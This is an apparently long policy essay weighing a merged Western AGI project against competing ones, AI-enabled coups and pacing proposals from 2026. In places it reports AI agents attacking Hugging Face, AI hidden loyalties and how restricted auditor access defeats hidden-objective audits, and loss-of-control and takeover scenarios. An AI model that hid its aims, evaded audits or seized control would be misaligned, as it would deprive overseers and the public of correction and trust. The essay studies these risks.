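Because Google and OpenAI are separate companies, Google could release four models while OpenAI held one back. If the leading American developers merged, no domestic rival could take the new project's customers when it slowed down, and all their safety staff could work on the same models. But one chief executive or one government would then control a technology that might decide who holds power. The formal models of AI races don't settle which effect matters more. Their results conflict on how extra competitors affect safety, and in them a race counts as a success even if the winner goes on to abuse the technology.

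### What a merger would change

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the argument for merging projects. Forethought, which published it, is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the reduction may be modest. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could use regulation to restrain several companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. In 2026, though, rivals copied each other's visible precautions much more readily than they slowed down for each other, and the federal government relied on a voluntary accord. The case for merging to reduce racing therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024.

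Merging the American projects could either help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling the companies' computers might speed up the work, and a bigger lead would leave more time to be careful later. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. A large project also brings bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger to voters as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to stop once it was ahead. The American missile build-up in the Cold War likewise continued after officials learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

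One project should be easier to guard, since thieves would have fewer security systems to try and the government would probably lend it its best protection. Suppose each of four projects independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one does is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), so a single project would be safer if its own chance was below 34%. That chance might well be higher than 10%, because spies would concentrate on the single project and start earlier. Forethought concludes that merging the projects would probably do more to keep weights from criminals than from China, which has both the means and a strong motive to steal them. The government could also protect several separate companies, or require them to protect themselves.

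Several projects can try different safety methods, but this helps only if the other projects can contain a failure at one of them. Suppose each of four projects independently has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 59%. If any project that keeps control can contain the rest, all four must fail, and the risk is 0.16%. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it recognised them as its own, but an AI that was improving itself quickly might not leave anyone time to respond. The projects would also share many errors because they train their models in similar ways.

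Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up. Everyone else would probably get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. A researcher who left a merged project would also have no other Western frontier developer to join, whereas Jan Leike could leave OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

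The founders of a single project could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbidding it to lobby. But the project could drop these rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson think merging would probably do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic has since given them more reason for concern. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms because it was a separate company, and nobody in a project that the department controlled would have been in the same position.

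They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their costs. To stop one company getting far ahead of the others, a government could make that company sell its rivals the weights of weaker models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

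### The Manhattan Trap

China would probably see a merger under government control as a bid to reach superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions made by supporters of such a bid, and argue that if these hold, the bid defeats itself. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

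China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. If China didn't understand the stakes, it would have no reason to attack, but it wouldn't be racing either, so the United States would have no reason to hurry. China might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the model weights, the United States would lose its lead, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

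If a project can gain a decisive advantage, it is also more likely to lose control of its AI. The advantage can be decisive only if capability rises too fast for rivals to respond, which leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the project does keep control, its leaders will have a system that can defeat foreign armies. Although the project was meant to protect democracy from China, they could also use the system to defeat their opponents at home and end democracy in the United States.

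Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race if the other races. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the United States first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their printed table seems to have two entries swapped. Read in the usual order, it gives a lone racer 0 and its restrained rival 2, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did. The version here follows their text. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that China will too, so it could accept quite imperfect evidence that China will.

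That conclusion depends heavily on valuing the lone racer's outcome at 2. If it were worth 12, each state would race whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1. Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would do badly because it must avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system. If it has an 80% chance of managing each, it manages all three only 51% of the time, and a clean victory would have to be worth about twice as much as mutual restraint to justify the race. At 95% each, the victory would have to be worth only about 17% more. The assumptions about military advantage and rationality don't supply these probabilities, so the trap doesn't follow from those assumptions alone.

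A state may also race because it doubts that its rival will hold back. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

The assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race, although mistaken fears could still start a war in a crisis.

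The Manhattan Trap argues against merging projects to win the race. Much of its case would not apply to a merger meant to slow development, provided that China believed the stated purpose.

### How a project's leaders could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden, examines the danger from a project's own leaders more closely. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

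If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. This could happen without anyone planning it. Ministries and companies could replace staff one department at a time to save money, and by the time a leader gave an unlawful order, few people might be left to refuse it.

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly being loyal to one person. A senior insider might arrange this during training, and if the AI helped to build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty. Auditors can sometimes detect hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth,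 which could only query the model from outside, failed. A chief executive who wanted to conceal an AI's loyalty could therefore defeat an audit by restricting the auditors' access.

Leaders might also keep the best systems for themselves. If a small group had the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and hackers while courts, legislators and journalists used much weaker models, the usual checks on that group would stop working well. Merging projects makes this easier because no competitor forces the merged project to release its best systems.

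Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power, and to have models audited for secret loyalties. They recommend that several independent bodies have access to the best systems and know what they can do. They also want to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to carry out a coup.

Training AI to refuse also creates problems. Katzke and Futerman compare such an AI to a soldier who disobeys illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis both sides claim the law supports them. An AI that overrules its operators is also harder to correct when its judgement is wrong. The American government may not allow such training, since the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. Wider access also gives criminals more opportunities, so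 it would be better to start with a few bodies, such as legislative auditors and a second developer.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and a chief executive commands no army, but these facts are more reassuring about companies than about governments. A head of government already commands the armed forces and is held back partly by the people who would have to carry out the orders. A national AI project could remove that restraint while answering to the same person.

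Human coups and loss of control over AI can also make each other more likely. Plotters who replaced people with AI would have to trust it with a great deal of power and would have few people left to keep it in check.

### When the better number changes

A simple calculation with invented percentages shows how much the choice between one project and several depends on the assumed risks. Suppose a single project has a 10% risk of losing control and a 5% risk that its leaders seize power. Suppose four competing projects have a combined 20% risk of losing control, because they hurry, but only a 2% risk that one project's leaders seize power, because the other three could expose or resist them. If only one of these outcomes can happen, the total risk is 15% for one project and 22% for four.

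In the table, loss of control comes first in each sum and seizure of power second.

| Assumptions | One project | Four projects | Better number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 + 5 = 15% | 20 + 2 = 22% | One |
| The single project has weak checks on its leaders | 10 + 15 = 25% | 20 + 2 = 22% | Four |
| Regulation stops most racing between the four | 10 + 5 = 15% | 12 + 2 = 14% | Four |
| The merger makes China race harder | 18 + 5 = 23% | 20 + 2 = 22% | Four |
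| Weak checks, but a seizure counts as half as bad | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5% | 20 + 1 = 21% | One |

A single project is better if merging lowers the risk of losing control by more percentage points than it raises the risk of a seizure. With the starting values, merging lowers the risk of losing control by 10 points and raises the risk of a seizure by 3, and the single project remains better until its seizure risk passes 12%.

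Informed people disagree about merging projects partly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%. If they are right, merging could lower that risk by less than 10 percentage points, and probably by far less. Merging could lower the risk by more if Christiano's estimate of 15% within three years is right, although Christiano did not draw that conclusion.

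A merger in 2026 would probably produce a project with weak checks, because Hadshar and Davidson found no plan for a single project with robust ones. But the argument for four projects is also weak unless regulation slows all of them.

### Arrangements in between

Rivals can share some safety work without merging. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with harmful requests. Such testing gives each company an expert critic, but it does not reduce the pressure to release quickly.

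Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The companies could no longer race to pretrain bigger models, and customers would still have a choice. But reinforcement learning after pretraining now adds much of a model's capability, so the companies might race at that stage instead. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

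Several governments could also own a project together. Hadshar has discussed possible forms on Forethought's podcast, including a project led by the United Nations and a coalition led by the United States. One precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with 61% of the votes, but a major decision needed a share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not make one alone.

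An AI coalition could use the same rule for large training runs. But votes would not stop the country hosting the data centres from seizing them, so the other members would need other leverage. The Netherlands has some because it supplies chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has some because it supplies chips. A coalition without China could still provoke it, and adding member countries would give spies more people to approach.

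Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design for such a project. The proposal is a work in progress, but governments have a reason to negotiate early. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. Countries that had not secured a vote by then might never get one.

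In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to building AGI. It also requires a company to trust a competitor, which becomes harder as enmity grows. Suppose two evenly matched developers are racing with a 30% risk of disaster, and the risk would fall to 10% if one stopped and helped the other. Enmity, e, is the share of the value of a safe outcome that a developer loses if its rival wins. Racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − e/2) to the potential helper and helping is worth 0.9 × (1 − e), so it should help only if e is below about 0.36. If the rival already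 had an 80% chance of winning, the limit would rise to about 0.59. The promise is therefore easiest to keep when a trusted rival is far ahead, but the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and their leaders distrust one another.

OpenAI has moved away from the promise without clearly withdrawing it. The charter was still on its website in June 2026. But in April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) noticed that they contain nothing about stepping aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that these five principles guide its work.

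The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman's principles offer people wide access to AI but not a choice between competing providers. By 30 November, OpenAI had endorsed that choice too. Its *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its preference for many successful companies over a "sole winner". This position is reasonable, but it also suits a company that intends to keep competing. NDTV Profit reports a different promise from the same statement, that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if the only way to do so would make people lose control of their own future. Keeping that promise would require OpenAI to stop its own work, but not to help a rival build superintelligence first.

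## How rivals could slow down together

By mid-September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. A company can slow down by itself, but it will do so sooner and for longer if it can count on its rivals to do the same.

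### What an agreement needs

An agreement to pace AI, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, needs five things.

The parties have to agree in advance on what starts the slowdown. If they agree only to slow down "when models become dangerous", they will argue about whether that moment has come. A measurable trigger, such as a test score or a share of computing power, leaves less to argue about.

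For rivals to slow down together, verification has to detect a breach quickly enough for the others to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can fail if companies can hide new AI models for long enough.

An agreement to slow down needs a penalty for breaking it. If a developer would gain $5 billion from a secret training run and inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter the run. A court can impose a penalty on a company, but a state that breaks an agreement mainly has to fear how the other state will respond.

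**Legal permission.** Competitors who agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law, even if their motive is safety.

A slowdown needs a rule for resuming, because companies won't join if they can't see how it ends. The way it ends also affects safety. During a long international slowdown, computing power barred from capability research could pile up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that developers could use all of it at once if the agreement then collapsed.

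### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the tools needed for an agreement but did not propose its terms, so OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the letter without promising to slow down. The request was still sensible, because verification tools take time to build. Both companies had raised the idea in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic had called for the option of a pause.

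In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded assessors. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

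The embedded assessors are the strongest part of the plan because they would make the other promises verifiable. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, METR depends on an invitation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start on common standards voluntarily while legislators worked on a law, because AI was advancing faster than Congress.

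Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War limits on missiles, ABC News reports. The comparison suggests that rivals might be willing to agree to a speed limit, but compliance would be hard to verify because satellites can't show what a data centre is running. Verification would need inspectors inside data centres or devices that reveal what the chips are doing.

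### A waiting period between generations

On 30 November, Amodei followed this plan with five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded assessors, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the compulsory tests. Under the pacing principle, the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

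The speed limit is the most specific of the five. It is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend it. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work.

The faster progress is, the more a fixed wait slows it. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if work on it couldn't begin until the newest model was allowed to help.

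| Time to build a generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.08 times as long | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.47 times | 3 times | 4 times |

These are upper limits, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But the pattern makes the rule easier to accept, because anyone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself quickly should expect the wait to slow progress very little.

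The rule also has gaps. Developers update their models constantly, so unless the law defines which updates count as a new model, a company could divide one large advance into many small ones. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because some research, such as work on how a model reasons, can make it both safer and more capable. The company also knows far more than a regulator about what an experiment is for.

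Amodei wants a law because a single company that breaks a voluntary promise can endanger the public. He also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump can veto a bill (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds majorities in both houses. A strict law is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him.

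OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Brockman complain about not knowing rivals' safety standards, which is an argument for verification. They also promise not to build superintelligence if people would lose control of their future. This gives a reason to stop, but it can't serve as a trigger for stopping until "control" has a test that outsiders can apply.

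### Limits based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a more measurable trigger eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code.

A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower values of both are better. For example, if a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

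OpenAI published its scores and the capabilities that appeared at each level. The table converts the scores to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI found or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
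| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | More new capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki warned of an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and thinks safety research will probably not keep up, even with AI's help, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set another limit, with its own condition. His plan has an explicit rule for resuming, which most other proposals lack. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, also falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, so a developer could often see that it was approaching a limit and stop in time.

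Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger, though, and Pachocki lists several. Developers use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scores also come from its internal code, so rivals would need a different test that nobody had trained on.

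Perplexity's failure to register reasoning is its most important flaw. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly everything OpenAI's models learned to do in that time. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agents learned to misbehave. Perplexity could still be one of several triggers. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought it better than a limit on computing power alone, because developers now gain so much by using that power more efficiently.

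Pachocki left the rest of the agreement open. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example milestone, but Reuters found that he had not said how anyone would measure it or who would check it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman backed him, but no other developer is known to have agreed.

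### Limiting computing power and the use of new models

The AI Futures Project wrote the most detailed plan in about a week after the employees' letter and calls it tentative. The plan assumes the US government would enforce the rules and offers four options.

| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Developers use all their computing power to serve outside customers | They could prepare training data for later, and it is only a stopgap |
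| Shares of computing power | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability |
| Older models only | Only models at least about nine months old can help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | For example, at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | It depends on assessors' judgement |

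Under the second option, developers would publish the results and most of the code from research done with computing power reserved for safety. This addresses the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research, because a company that secretly used that computing power to improve capability would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers might avoid testing their best methods for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would start by reserving a small share, perhaps 5%, and let auditors approve exceptions.

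It considers the risk limit best in principle, because a developer could move faster by being safer. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would combine their estimates. The example limit of 1% a month is far above aircraft standards, which allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would have a combined 42% chance of catastrophe after 18 months, and 60% after 30 months. If pacing makes the dangerous period longer, the monthly limit has to fall, or the delay could increase total risk. The government should therefore set a limit for the whole period and divide it between the companies.

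The proposed trigger for strict pacing is "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all of them want to try a moderate version immediately. Starting early is wise because companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that Automated Coder has arrived. It would also give auditors and officials time to learn the work before mistakes become irreversible.

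### The White House Accord and antitrust law

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it was following the Accord, but the company could avoid this by withdrawing openly.

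The Accord doesn't limit speed, but its auditors could later help verify a pacing agreement. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the Accord's aim of common standards.

Antitrust law makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers could therefore probably agree on how to test a model, but agreeing on when to train one would carry a much larger legal risk.

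The president's signature doesn't remove this antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress can grant an exemption, but Stanton reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled since then. Another route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover an agreement to slow down.

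Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. He is right about safety work and about pauses that a company chooses alone. A company can lawfully pause and hope that its rivals follow, but without an agreement it can't require them to.

The table compares the main proposals by the five requirements.

| | Trigger | Verification | Cost of a breach | Legal permission | Resuming |
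|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter** | Left open | New tools, still to be built | Left open | Government support | Left open |
| **Amodei's September plan** | Left open | Embedded assessors | Mainly lost reputation | Needs government help | Left open |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | A powerful new model, or capability limits still to be set | Official or licensed testers, and embedded assessors | The government can block a model | An act of Congress | After the wait, or when safeguards catch up |
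| **Pachocki's limits** | Perplexity and other measures | Left open | Left open | Left open | A monitoring milestone |
| **AI Futures Project's plan** | Automated Coder | Auditors inside companies | Government penalties | Federal rules | Limits change with the measured risk and China's progress |
| **White House Accord** | None for speed | External auditor | None in law | No antitrust exemption | Not applicable |

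Amodei's proposed law and the AI Futures Project's plan are the closest to a complete agreement between rivals, but both depend on a government that has so far refused to act. Pachocki's limits could improve either proposal. For example, they could help specify which capabilities would trigger the pacing rule, which Amodei has not yet done.

### Who would benefit and who would regulate

Many people suspect the companies want rules for their own benefit. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Scientific American similarly noted that Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed for its listing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

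Whether a mandatory waiting period would protect established companies depends more on its design than on Amodei's motives. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, it would slow the leader and let followers catch up. If it applied to every model above a fixed level of capability, a newcomer would eventually face the same delay with much less money to survive it. Expensive licences and long reports would favour established companies most. Legislators who worry about protecting incumbents should therefore apply the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, and keep licences cheap and reports short.

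Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder who opposes Amodei's proposals, has a different objection about the regulator, which is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it, according to Freedom Bunker. This objection is stronger than the one about incumbents, because the Department of Defense had already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. An agency with a secret or highly subjective test could do the same to any developer the president disliked.

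The AI Futures Project accepts that its favourite option, the risk limit, is the most open to such abuse, because an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. Limits on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, and cheating would leave clearer evidence. This is a good reason to begin with them, even though they slow progress less precisely. A law could also require several assessors whom the government can't dismiss, published reasons for their decisions, and a quick appeal to a court.

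Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban needs no rule for deciding when it is safe to resume, but it needs a trigger and verification just as much as a waiting period does. Legislators would have to define superintelligence so that the ban stops developers before they build it, and they would still have to consider what other countries do.

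### A rival state that won't stop

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" and that strict rules could let China close the gap. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. China's government supports international rules in principle. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but he also warned that a few countries and companies could come to control the technology.

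Amodei's plan gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. He wants the United States to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, while asking China to cooperate. He argues that a longer American lead would give companies room to be careful. That may be true of a slowdown within the United States, but a Chinese leader who expects the restrictions to continue has less reason to accept an agreement that would preserve the gap. If the United States wants a joint speed limit, it may eventually have to offer to relax some export controls in return for inspections.

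The two governments have at least started talking. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel does not slow AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

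In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing at all, much as Rendall and colleagues do. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this reading. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services, and aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. But DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as a goal. The companies' ambitions don't prove that the state shares them, but the government could quickly adopt the same goal if it thought the prize was large enough.

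The United States could benefit from slowing AI development even if China did not. Slower American progress at the frontier would leave Chinese developers less to copy and give American companies time to secure their models before those models became more valuable. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, and says that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time.

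That safety valve depends on officials judging correctly when China is getting close. During the missile gap, American officials badly overestimated Soviet progress, which they couldn't see. They might overestimate China in the same way and end the slowdown too early, or underestimate a secret Chinese project and end it too late. Still, the United States doesn't need certainty about China to try a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up at most a quarter of the estimated year for each generation of models.

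*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states restrain each other through fear instead of trust. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and models it on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper argues that something like this deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. It recommends that states make it more stable by explaining which actions would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

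Deterrence of this kind requires no treaty or antitrust exemption, and the threat of sabotage might bring a reluctant state to negotiate. But it needs a clear trigger even more than an ordinary agreement does, since a mistake could start a war. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for AI dominance may look like an ordinary commercial training run. Sabotage may also fail. If a state detected 70% of dangerous projects and its attacks stopped 70% of those, about half of all dangerous projects would still survive. The threat would also encourage states to hide their projects, disperse them or finish them sooner, which would make inspections harder and leave less time for safety work. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for verification, although the threat of it gives both governments a reason to want inspectors.
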